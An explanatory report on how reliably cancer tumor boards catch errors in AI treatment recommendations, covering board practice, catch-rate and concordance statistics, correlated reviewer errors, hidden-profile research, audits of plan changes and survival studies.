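# Do expert review panels reliably catch errors in AI recommendations? The evidence from tumor boards

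## Tumor boards, and what catching an AI error means

A tumor board is a regular meeting where cancer specialists from several disciplines discuss individual patients and recommend treatment. It is called a multidisciplinary team meeting in Britain and a multidisciplinary cancer conference in Canada. A molecular tumor board is a more specialized kind, whose members interpret the genetic test results of a patient's tumor and match them to drugs or clinical trials.

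Hospitals have begun to try out decision support in these meetings, using software that recommends a treatment or estimates a risk for a particular patient. Many of the newer tools are large language models, which are AI models trained on text that can read a case description and write a recommendation. Some of their recommendations are wrong. Hospitals and regulators count on human reviewers to stop the wrong advice before it harms anyone, and in cancer care the reviewer is often the board. It is hard to find out how well boards do this, because many of the published numbers measure how often boards and AI agree, and a board can agree with an AI for bad reasons.

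### How a board works

*Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) describes the usual core of a board as a surgeon, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist, with nurses, pharmacists, psychologists or geneticists in support. Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016) observed four London boards for *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. These boards also had an administrative coordinator, and a surgeon chaired each one.

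Someone has to register each patient before the meeting. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations With Locally Run Large Language Models* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two language models on a working board at the university hospital in Mainz. The registration there included the diagnosis, the tumor's stage, imaging and pathology reports, earlier treatment, other illnesses and the question for the board, and a doctor checked that it was complete. Under NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020), the referring clinician is responsible for the accuracy of this information. Even so, the information is often incomplete. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), a survey of 1,455 British staff who attend boards, 44% named insufficient detail on referral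 forms as a frequent problem and 40% named missing pathology results.

*Leading the fight against liver cancer in Sub-Saharan Africa*, an account of Tanzania's first liver tumor board, describes how the meeting runs. A doctor takes five minutes to present the patient's history, laboratory results and presumed diagnosis, and to ask a question. The radiologists project the scans and explain them to the others. The chair then asks each specialty for remarks, and the members settle on a recommendation.

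That board takes one to five patients per meeting. British boards go much faster. The typical meeting in the Royal College of Radiologists survey has 11 to 20 people and covers 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours. Breast cancer boards cover 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes each. NHS England cites an earlier finding that boards discussed around half of patients for two minutes or less. Any check of an AI recommendation during the meeting has to fit into that time.

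A tumor board can't catch an error in a case it never discusses, and many patients' cases are never discussed. NHS England lets boards list routine cases without discussing them if a standard treatment protocol fits. In India, about half of the boards surveyed in *Profiling of tumour board characteristics and functioning for cancer care under hospitals registered under National Cancer Registry Programme in India* took only selected cases, most often late-stage ones.

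A tumor board makes a recommendation, but the treating doctor and the patient make the decision, according to both ACCC's *Tumor Boards*, an American definition, and NHS England. Cancer Care Ontario likewise holds the individual physician responsible for the final choice. The doctor also bears legal risk. In *Are multidisciplinary teams a legal shield or just a clinical comfort blanket?*, Howard warns British doctors that if a patient is harmed, reviewers will examine the primary doctor's actions whatever the team decided.

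So there is one more human check after the board, and it sometimes changes the patient's care. Riner, Alobuia and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Documentation*, audited 991 patients whose cases went to six boards at one American cancer center. Where a note recorded the board's recommendation, the patient's care followed it 88.4% of the time, and the most common reason for departing from it was the patient's preference. But only about half of the patients had a separate note of the discussion in their medical record, and fewer than a third of those notes listed the specialties present. Such records would often not show whether a board had considered and rejected AI advice.

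### How AI advice reaches a board, and why people have to check it

AI advice can arrive before the meeting, during it, or after a first decision. Before the meeting, software can condense the patient's history or screen the case against guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* recommends this supporting role. During the meeting, members can have the recommendation in front of them as they talk. In Mainz, the board decided first and looked at the software's recommendation afterwards, because the ethics committee did not want the software to steer the decision. One reason for human review is technical. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that language models often struggle with rare but clinically important situations, and they expect very high-risk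 uses to keep needing human oversight. Another reason is accountability for the result. In *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, Gallagher (2026) reports that members of a conference panel in November 2026 agreed that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them. One panelist, the oncologist Johnetta Blakely, held herself responsible for any order with her name on it. Another, Larry Bilbrey, described a recent contract with the AI company Anthropic that places no liability on the vendor. In European law, Article 14 of the AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard or override their output.

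Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which is the main threat to that oversight. It does not specify how many errors those people should catch or require anyone to measure this. The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that devices containing AI remain subject to the high-risk rules, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for that group of products. In the meantime, oncologists have professional advice, such as the *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, in which the European Society for Medical Oncology warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use.

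### The measures

We can say that a board caught an error only if we know there was one. Researchers score answers against a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct. It may be a published guideline, the judgment of outside experts, or a board's decision.

Concordance is the share of cases in which two sources, such as an AI and a board, give the same recommendation. Some of that agreement would come about by luck, and kappa is a measure that corrects for it:

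$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each source picks each option. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. Suppose an AI and a board each recommend surgery for 90 of 100 patients and give the same answer for 86. Chance would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.22. If each had recommended surgery for half the patients, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is therefore less misleading than percent agreement when one treatment dominates. It doesn't measure who is right, because two sources that make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

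Two other rates measure review directly. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewers reject or correct. The false rejection rate is the share of its right recommendations that they reject. A study needs both, because a board that rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject all the right ones.

Take an AI that gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The board rejects 15 of them.

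| | Board accepts | Board rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| AI is wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The board catches 6 of the AI's 10 errors, a catch rate of 60%. It wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 correct recommendations, a false rejection rate of 10%. It agrees with the AI in 85% of cases. A board that approved every recommendation would agree in 100% of cases and catch no errors.

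The 85% reveals remarkably little. If the board had rejected all 10 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones, agreement would still be 85%, with a catch rate of 100%. If it had rejected 15 right ones and let every error pass, agreement would again be 85%, and the catch rate zero. In general, with $e$ for the AI's error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false rejection rate,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \big(e\,c + (1-e)\,f\big)$$

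which is one equation with two unknowns even when somebody has told us $e$. Concordance between AI tools and boards commonly falls between 70% and 90%, by the count of *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025), and no catch rate follows from that range.

Catch rates are also imprecise when a study includes few AI errors. If a board catches six of ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The more accurate the AI, the more cases a study needs to collect enough errors for a useful estimate.

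Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. In the example, its rate is 40%, which is one minus the catch rate. This calculation holds only if every rejection of a wrong recommendation counts as a catch, which is a generous standard because a board can replace one wrong treatment with another. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, is one of several causes of over-reliance. A board may also accept a wrong recommendation after careful thought because its members lack a fact about the patient or hold a mistaken belief that the software's advice also reflects.

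The choice of reference standard can invalidate the calculation. Like many other studies, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* scores language models by kappa and accuracy against a board's decisions. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model resembles a board, but it cannot also test the board, because it assumes the board is right and counts every departure from its decision as the AI's mistake.

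### Three kinds of error

Some AI recommendations plainly contradict a fact or a guideline. The models in Mainz sometimes recommended adjuvant treatment, which is given after surgery to keep the cancer from returning, for patients without the risk factors that call for it, and sometimes omitted it for patients who had them. For each model, board members there flagged factual errors for four of the 17 patients. Such errors are the easiest to study, because researchers can check the advice against a document, and probably the easiest to catch, because a specialist who knows the guideline can spot them quickly.

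Other recommendations would suit many patients with the same diagnosis but overlook a fact about this one. In Mainz, surgeons had examined a patient's throat and only taken tissue samples, but the software mistook this for an operation that had left some tumor behind. It also overlooked earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents. Knowing the guideline does not help much with such errors. Somebody has to know the fact, from the file or from having met the patient, which is one reason *The Interdisciplinary Management of Lung Cancer in the European Community* recommends that at least one person present know the case. If the fact is missing from the referral and nobody in the room has met the patient, even an excellent board will miss the error. A board can also miss it when an AI has written the case summary and left out the detail that would have exposed its mistake.

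Competent experts also disagree about some choices. Buhr and colleagues accept that a patient may have more than one correct treatment plan, even with guidelines, because so much depends on other illnesses, the patient's wishes and what the hospital does well. Boards given the same case do not always make the same choice. When the AI picks one defensible option and the board picks another, the board has not caught an error. A study with a single reference answer must still count the case as an error by the AI or the board, which can change the catch rate drastically. Suppose that 4 of the 10 "wrong" recommendations in the example were really defensible alternatives. The table would be the same whether the board rejected or accepted those four, but if it rejected them all, it caught only 2 of the 6 real errors (33%), and if it accepted them all, it caught all 6.

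To measure a catch rate, researchers need recommendations they know to be wrong without relying on the board being tested. The board must see those recommendations, and researchers need a record of what it did with each one. Everyday practice supplies few such cases, so some researchers deliberately insert wrong recommendations, called planted errors, and check whether the reviewers notice them. Most research on tumor boards had another purpose, such as finding out whether the meetings change treatment or whether a model could imitate them. Those results can still bear on error-catching, but readers first need to know whether a study measured the catch rate or something else.

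## When several reviewers should catch more errors than one

A board seems safer than a single doctor because every member would have to miss an AI's error for it to go through. Suppose one objection is enough to stop a recommendation, and each of $n$ reviewers misses a given error with probability $m$. If the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, the panel misses the error with probability $m^n$. Five reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

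The same rule makes a panel reject many of the AI's correct recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, at least one of the five will object to 41%. A panel can avoid this by acting only when a majority objects, which brings the false rejection rate below 1%. But it then catches only about 68% of the errors, little better than the 60% that one reviewer catches alone.

The 68% is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. According to *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), the theorem assumes that a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It also assumes that the voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these conditions a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If the probability is below one half,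 a larger group is less likely to be right. For example, if each reviewer notices only 40% of the errors, a majority of five catches about 32%, and a majority of 15 catches about 21%.

Boards probably fall between the two rules. In a discussion like the Tanzanian liver board's, a lone objector can win, but only by persuading the others. Both calculations also assume that the reviewers are independent, which is a more serious problem.

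### Why members miss the same errors

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual causes: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. If one person makes an error, the evidence may be misleading, so the others are more likely to have made one too. Board members read or hear the same case summary, know the same guidelines and often have the same two minutes to consider the case.

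A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a share $s$ of cases the members effectively have one judgment between them, and that otherwise they judge independently:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = s\,m + (1-s)\,m^n$$

With $s = 0.5$ and the same five reviewers, the one-objection panel misses about 20% of errors instead of 1%. Almost all of that comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on $n$, so a panel of 50 would still miss about 20%. Even if the five reviewers shared a judgment in only a tenth of cases, they would miss about 5%.

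The 0.5 is only an illustration, though engineers have long used the same number. THERP, a standard method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, has a formula for "high dependence" between two actions. If the second action fails with probability $k$ on its own, it fails with probability $(1+k)/2$ once the first has failed. For $k = 0.4$ that is 70%, the same as the half-shared model gives for a second reviewer after the first has missed an error. But Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the method's levels of dependence never had a documented technical basis. They estimated the dependence from student operators on a plant simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, with at most 16 trials per pair. In each trial the same person performed both actions, so these values can't be applied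 to a board.

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. Some safety systems run several separately written programs and use the majority's answer, in the hope that the programs won't fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification without discussing the work with each other, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled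 one arrangement of the points and forgot another.

Differences in difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Eckhardt and Lee had proposed a theory of such coincident failures in 1985, in which separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. The same applies to reviewers. Suppose half of an AI's errors are easy, with each reviewer missing 10% of them, and half are hard, with each missing 70%. The average miss rate is still 40%, and the reviewers are still independent on any one case. But a one-objection panel of five now misses 8% of the errors, and a majority panel catches 58%, slightly fewer than the 60% that one reviewer catches alone.

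Doctors' diagnoses show a similar pattern. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, took diagnoses that British general practitioners had made alone, sorted the doctors into simulated groups and gave each group its members' most common answer. In a set of nine written cases, where individual doctors without software support averaged 63% accuracy, grouping improved accuracy in eight. In a set of 12 cases played by actors, where the average was 48%, grouping reduced accuracy in five. Grouping did worst on the hard cases, and its effect also depended on how often the doctors made the same errors. The groups never met, so the study doesn't show how discussion would change the results. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*,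 also pooled independent diagnoses and found that groups of two to nine were more accurate than individual physicians.

Shared evidence limits how accurate a panel can be, whatever its size. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels work from shared evidence. They prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the case summary lacks the decisive fact for 20% of the AI's errors, a board that relies on the summary alone can't be expected to catch more than about 80% of the errors, however many specialists attend.

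Members also influence each other directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "opinion leader" model in which each person copies a leader with some probability. If four members each copy the chair half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the one-objection panel misses about 10% of errors. Copying the chair would be unwise even if the chair were experienced. When Blanchard and colleagues gave each virtual group the diagnosis of its most senior doctor, the groups were generally less accurate than the average individual. To know whether real boards defer to their senior members, we need evidence from people who have observed the meetings.

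AI advice that everyone sees first can sway a panel the way an opinion leader does. This is particularly harmful here because the panel is meant to catch the cases where the AI is wrong. If each of the five members copies the AI half the time and otherwise misses 40% of errors, each member's miss rate rises from 40% to 70%. The table gives catch rates for the same panel of five under each assumption.

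| How the members judge | One member alone | One objection is enough | A majority must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 99% | 68% |
| One shared judgment in half of the cases | 60% | 79% | 64% |
| Four members each copy the chair half the time | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| Half of the errors are easy, half are hard | 60% | 92% | 58% |
| Each member adopts the AI's advice half the time | 30% | 83% | 16% |

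The last row still depends on the assumption that members copy the AI independently of one another. If the whole board adopts the AI's advice together in half of the cases, even the one-objection panel misses about 51% of the errors.

There is one good theoretical reason to expect a board to catch more errors than a single reviewer. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, and finds that this variety makes the programs less likely to fail at the same time. A board has similar variety, since a pathologist and a surgeon have different training and look at different material. But this variety also means that fewer members are competent to judge any particular point. If only the radiologist can recognize an error, a board of 15 has one effective reviewer for it.

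### Facts that only one member knows

Only one panel member may know the fact that makes an AI recommendation wrong, while the others have good reason to accept it. Suppose the AI recommends intensive chemotherapy and the summary supports it. The nurse, who saw the patient last week, may know that he now spends most of the day in bed, or the radiologist may remember an earlier scan on which the "new" lesion was already visible. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a discussion of group decisions in pediatric cardiology, gives the patient's current wellbeing as an example of a fact that only one member of a clinical team may know.

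Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The information that all members share favors the worse option, and only the information that members hold individually shows that the other is better. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a typical setup in which three judges compare two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. Each judge learns all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, and all of B's strengths but only two of B's weaknesses, so every judge initially prefers B. The group can discover that A is better only if the judges tell each other the facts they hold individually.

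Groups are bad at bringing up facts that only one member knows. Part of the reason is that a fact five people know has five chances of being mentioned. If each person mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996) tested predictions from this kind of sampling model on three-person teams of physicians diagnosing hypothetical cases. The teams were more likely to discuss shared information, and they raised it earlier.

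In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), 24 teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student diagnosed patients played by actors. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped patient interview before the team met to make a diagnosis. In half of the cases, only one version contained information crucial to the diagnosis. The teams gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in those cases than in the control cases. A 1998 study by Larson, Christensen and colleagues, also titled *Diagnosing groups*, found that pooling unshared information improved the accuracy of physician teams, while pooling shared information did not.

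*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Financial incentives don't seem to solve this problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups offered money to find the best option still chose an inferior one most of the time.

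Hearing others' preferences early can also keep members from finding the right answer. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts first and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. An AI recommendation at the top of the case file is much like a preference stated first, although these experiments involved no AI.

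Sharing the fact may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people individual information about a hiring decision and then a record of a discussion that revealed every fact. People still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. The researchers attribute this to people judging new facts by how well they fit the preference they already have. So for a board to catch such an error, the nurse has to see that the fact matters, say so, and get the others to change their minds. If these steps succeed 90%, 70% and 80% of the time, the board catches about half of such errors.

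Those percentages are invented, and the experiments can't supply real ones. Researchers design hidden profiles so that the shared facts mislead, and they often use temporary groups, so the failure rates don't show how often boards face such cases or fail at them. Boards also have an advantage over many experimental groups, because everyone present knows that the radiologist has seen the scans. According to Nicholson and colleagues, making it clearer who knows what is one of the measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. A good chair could ask for the missing facts, but Soukup and colleagues found that the more surgical input the surgeons chairing the London boards gave, the less chairing they did.

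### When clinicians and language models fail on the same cases

In these calculations, $m$ is the miss rate *on the cases the AI gets wrong*. A board's general accuracy doesn't give this rate if the AI tends to fail on the same cases as the doctors. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, make this overlap the main test of whether a hospital should adopt a language model. They argue that clinicians and models have different weaknesses: fatigue and recently seen cases sway clinicians, while models fabricate content and change their answers when the same information is reordered. The two might therefore fail on different cases, but their failures could still overlap because models may pick up biases from the human-written text they learn from, and some cases are hard for everyone.

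The cited evidence on whether clinicians and AI make different errors is mixed. In a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, a physician and a model differed more in their errors than two models did. In mammography, however, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Any independence can also be lost when the clinician or the model sees the other's answer. In 58 sampled cases from one randomized trial, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. This copying is a problem for any hospital that uses a model as a second opinion.

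Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that each hospital would run before adopting a model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then gets the same information, and assessors score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Every case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. This audit can't show what clinicians do once they see the model's advice, so the hospital would repeat it with clinicians using the model.

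Their worked example has 1,000 invented cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is 2.1 times that. The model makes 75 errors, and the clinicians are right on 60 of those cases, so clinicians who held to their own judgment would catch 80% of the model's errors. Their overall accuracy alone would suggest a catch rate of 90.5%.

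The audit needs a very large number of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as a possible limit, refusing a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the level expected by chance. A pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few cancer centers could assemble 20,000 cases with an agreed right answer, let alone do so again after each update to the model, as the proposal requires.

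The paper is a proposal with no clinical data of its own, and its authors know of no hospital that has published the four-way count for its own cases. It also covers only a single clinician and a model. An audit of a board would have to record each member's judgment before the discussion as well as the board's decision afterward, because the final decision alone can't show whether every member missed the error or someone noticed it but failed to persuade the others.

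### What the evidence has to supply

The theory predicts that boards will be best at catching errors that contradict a guideline most members know, provided that members form their own judgments before seeing the advice and the board takes even a single objection seriously. Boards should do much worse when the case summary is misleading or only one quiet member knows the decisive fact. Adding members should help little in those cases unless a new member brings different information.

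The size of these differences depends on how often individual specialists notice an AI's errors with and without its advice in front of them, how often board members miss the same error, and how often a fact known to one person reaches the discussion and changes the decision. No theorem provides these rates, so studies have to measure them, and they need to report the false rejection rate as well. Experiments with wrong AI advice, including one on groups and some field experiments in lung cancer care, come closest to measuring how far the advice itself shifts people's judgment. The oldest evidence on boards addresses the simpler question of how often they change a plan that a doctor has already made.

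## Audits of how often boards change a doctor's plan

Tumor boards were reviewing doctors' plans long before they reviewed AI recommendations. The two tasks are similar because in both, the board considers a proposed treatment and accepts it, adds to it or replaces it. If boards are good at catching doctors' mistakes, that is some reason to hope they will also catch errors in AI recommendations.

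Auditors usually compare the plan a doctor recorded before the meeting with the board's decision and count the differences. Recording the plan beforehand matters because a doctor who states it only after the discussion may remember it as closer to the board's decision than it was. Auditors differ widely in what they count as a change.

### The Karachi audit

*Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board* (Qureshi, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) draws on the records of 216 patients whose cases went before a board at a public hospital in Karachi between 2021 and 2023. More than half had cancer of the esophagus, and about three quarters had stage III or IV disease.

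The board kept the surgeon's plan for 79 patients (36.6%), added to it for 83 (38.4%), for example with chemotherapy before the operation, and replaced it for 54 (25.0%). The most common reason for replacing a plan was the stage of the cancer on the scans (25 patients), followed by the patient's fitness for surgery (12), the tissue findings (9) and the clinical assessment (8).

The board rarely changed the aim of treatment. The surgeons had planned curative treatment for 191 patients and palliative care, which eases symptoms without aiming at a cure, for the other 25. The board moved four patients from curative to palliative treatment and one the other way, which is 2.3% of the total. The kappa of 0.89 in the paper's abstract measures the surgeons' agreement with the board only on this choice between cure and palliation. It is easy to misread as near-complete agreement on the whole plan,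 but the board changed something in the plans of 63% of patients.

Qureshi and colleagues think the board rarely changed the aim of treatment because the surgeons' first assessments were precise. Another possible explanation is that all the unit's surgeons also sat on the board.

Some of the agreement may therefore come from surgeons endorsing their own plans, or from colleagues deferring to them. The audit also excluded nine records that lacked the tissue type, grade or stage, so it provides little evidence of how the board handles cases with missing information.

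### Other boards

In Riyadh, a gastrointestinal board changed the plans for 37 of 104 patients (36%), as AlFarhan, Algwaiz and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of GI Tumor Board on Patient Management and Adherence to Guidelines*. The board also made 31 new findings, mostly in scans (14) and tissue samples (11).

A sarcoma board in Miami is a closer parallel to AI advice because it reviewed written recommendations. Jubane, Rennick and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations*, compared radiologists' reports with the board's conclusions in 283 cases. About a third of the reports came from outside the hospital, so their writers probably did not attend the board's meetings.

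The board and the radiology reports agreed on the status of the disease in 86.2% of the 248 cases the researchers could compare (kappa 0.78). Radiologists reported that the cancer had grown or returned in 54.4% of these cases, and the board in 44.4%. They agreed much less often on what to do next. Only 97 reports made a recommendation, and the board's matched it 36% of the time (kappa 0.18). Radiologists preferred another scan soon, while the board more often wanted a biopsy or a referral to a surgeon or radiation specialist.

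Jubane and colleagues describe some of the radiologists' readings as misinterpretations, but they had no independent evidence of which tumors had grown. Much of the disagreement about next steps may also reflect the different jobs of radiologists and the board. The board often recommended starting or changing a drug treatment, which no radiology report did.

The table gives rates from other audits, as cited by Qureshi and colleagues, AlFarhan and colleagues, *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management*, and *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* (Di Pilla, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022).

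| Cancer | Share of plans changed |
|---|---|
| Gynecologic | 20% |
| Testicle | 29% |
| Colorectal | 31% |
| Kidney | 36% |
| Lung and esophagus | 40% |
| Bladder | 44% |
| Head and neck | 22% and 60% |
| Pancreas | 25% and 72% |
| Breast | 41%, 52% and 66% |

Two audits of the same cancer can differ as much as audits of different cancers, partly because they count different things. The 60% for head and neck cancer includes changes to the stage as well as the treatment, and the 25% for the pancreas includes other diseases of the upper digestive tract. One breast cancer audit from 2006 is also cited with two different results. Di Pilla and colleagues report that the board changed the surgical plan for 52% of its 149 patients, while AlFarhan and colleagues give 11%.

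How often a board changes a doctor's plan also depends on which patients it sees. A board that mostly reviews its own members' routine patients has less to change. The kidney, bladder and testicular patients had received their diagnoses elsewhere before a large American institution reviewed them, and its board changed the diagnosis itself in 23% of the bladder cases.

### Whether the changes were corrections

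A change rate has the same weakness as concordance. The share of doctors' plans that the board rejects is $ec + (1-e)f$, where $e$ is now the share of those plans that are wrong, and $c$ and $f$ are again the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Suppose we count as rejected only the 25% of plans that the Karachi board replaced. If 30% of the surgeons' plans were wrong, the board could have caught 80% of the errors while rejecting hardly any good plans. If only 10% were wrong, it could have caught half of the errors and rejected 22% of the good plans. The audit fits either case, and also a board that mostly swapped one defensible treatment for another.

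To tell these apart, outside experts could judge both plans for each patient without knowing which one came from the board. None of the three audits in Karachi, Riyadh and Miami did this.

Comparing a board's recommendations with guidelines is an easier check. In Riyadh, 153 of the board's 158 recommendations (97%) followed the American guidelines that the hospital used. AlFarhan and colleagues conclude that the board improves adherence, but they didn't measure how many of the doctors' original plans followed the guidelines. If 95% already did, the board improved adherence very little. They instead compare the 97% with rates of 34.5% to 37.2% from studies of other patients with ovarian and pancreatic cancer. They also cite a breast cancer study in which 41% of proposed treatments changed in line with the guidelines. That is closer to a count of corrections, although a plan that departs from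 a guideline may still suit the patient.

Follow-up sometimes reveals a board's own mistakes. *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice* (Vinod, Wellege and colleagues, 2021) followed 771 patients of nine Australian boards for up to a year. In three cases, doctors dropped the board's recommendation because the pathology had changed. Two patients turned out not to have cancer, and the third had a tumor that had spread to the lung from elsewhere rather than a primary lung cancer.

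Hollunder, Herrlinger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions*, checked 3,815 cases from three boards in Bonn. Doctors overrode the board in 76 cases, about 21 of them because the board had lacked information and recommended something inappropriate. Those 21 are about 0.6% of all cases, which is a minimum because the researchers looked for reasons only where treatment had departed from the recommendation. They would not have counted a mistaken recommendation that doctors followed.

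### Survival

If boards correct many serious errors, patients whose cases they review might live longer than other patients. Researchers usually compare the two groups with a hazard ratio, which is the death rate among reviewed patients divided by the rate among the others over the same period. A ratio of 0.80 means that reviewed patients died at a rate 20% lower than the others.

Most published comparisons favor boards. *Management changes and survival outcomes for cancer patients after multidisciplinary team discussion* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), covers 37 studies with adjusted hazard ratios and 56,187 patients. Every study found a lower risk of death with board review, but the ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.96. A ratio of 0.1 means a 90% lower risk of death, which is a larger effect than most cancer drugs have and is hard to attribute to board review.

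Selection explains at least some of these results. *Do Multidisciplinary Team (MDT) processes influence survival in patients with colorectal cancer?* (Munro, Brown and colleagues, 2015) is the best illustration. It covered all 586 patients diagnosed with colorectal cancer in one Scottish region over two years, and compared the 411 whose doctors carried out a board recommendation with the 175 whose cases never reached the board or whose doctors didn't follow its advice. After adjustment for age, stage, other illnesses and several other factors, the first group had a hazard ratio of 0.73 for death from the cancer relative to the second.

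The researchers then removed the 45 patients who had died within six weeks of diagnosis. The comparison group accounted for 41 of them, many too ill for any meeting to help. The hazard ratio became 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.42. The study therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it shows how a few early deaths can make a benefit appear where there may be none.

A related problem is immortal time bias. A patient has to survive until the board meets, or until the recommended treatment starts, to count as a board patient. Anyone who dies earlier is counted in the comparison group, which lowers that group's survival. *Multidisciplinary tumor boards and their analyses* makes this objection to a study by Freytag and colleagues. In that study, only patients with more than three board discussions lived significantly longer than patients with none, but patients who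 die quickly don't live long enough to have that many discussions.

Comparing patients treated before and after a hospital introduces its board avoids bias from the choice of which patients to discuss, but other improvements in care over the same period can distort the result. A Danish study of rectal cancer, cited by Munro and colleagues, found no clear difference (hazard ratio 0.94, interval 0.79 to 1.12).

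Molecular tumor boards have been studied in randomized trials, which assign patients to different kinds of care by chance. Russo, Giacobini and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features*, combined studies of treatments that these boards recommended. The hazard ratio for death was 0.62 in retrospective studies, which look back through records. In five randomized trials it was 0.87, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.01, which just includes no effect. The disease did progress more slowly in the trials, with a hazard ratio of 0.73, although the delay was often only weeks.

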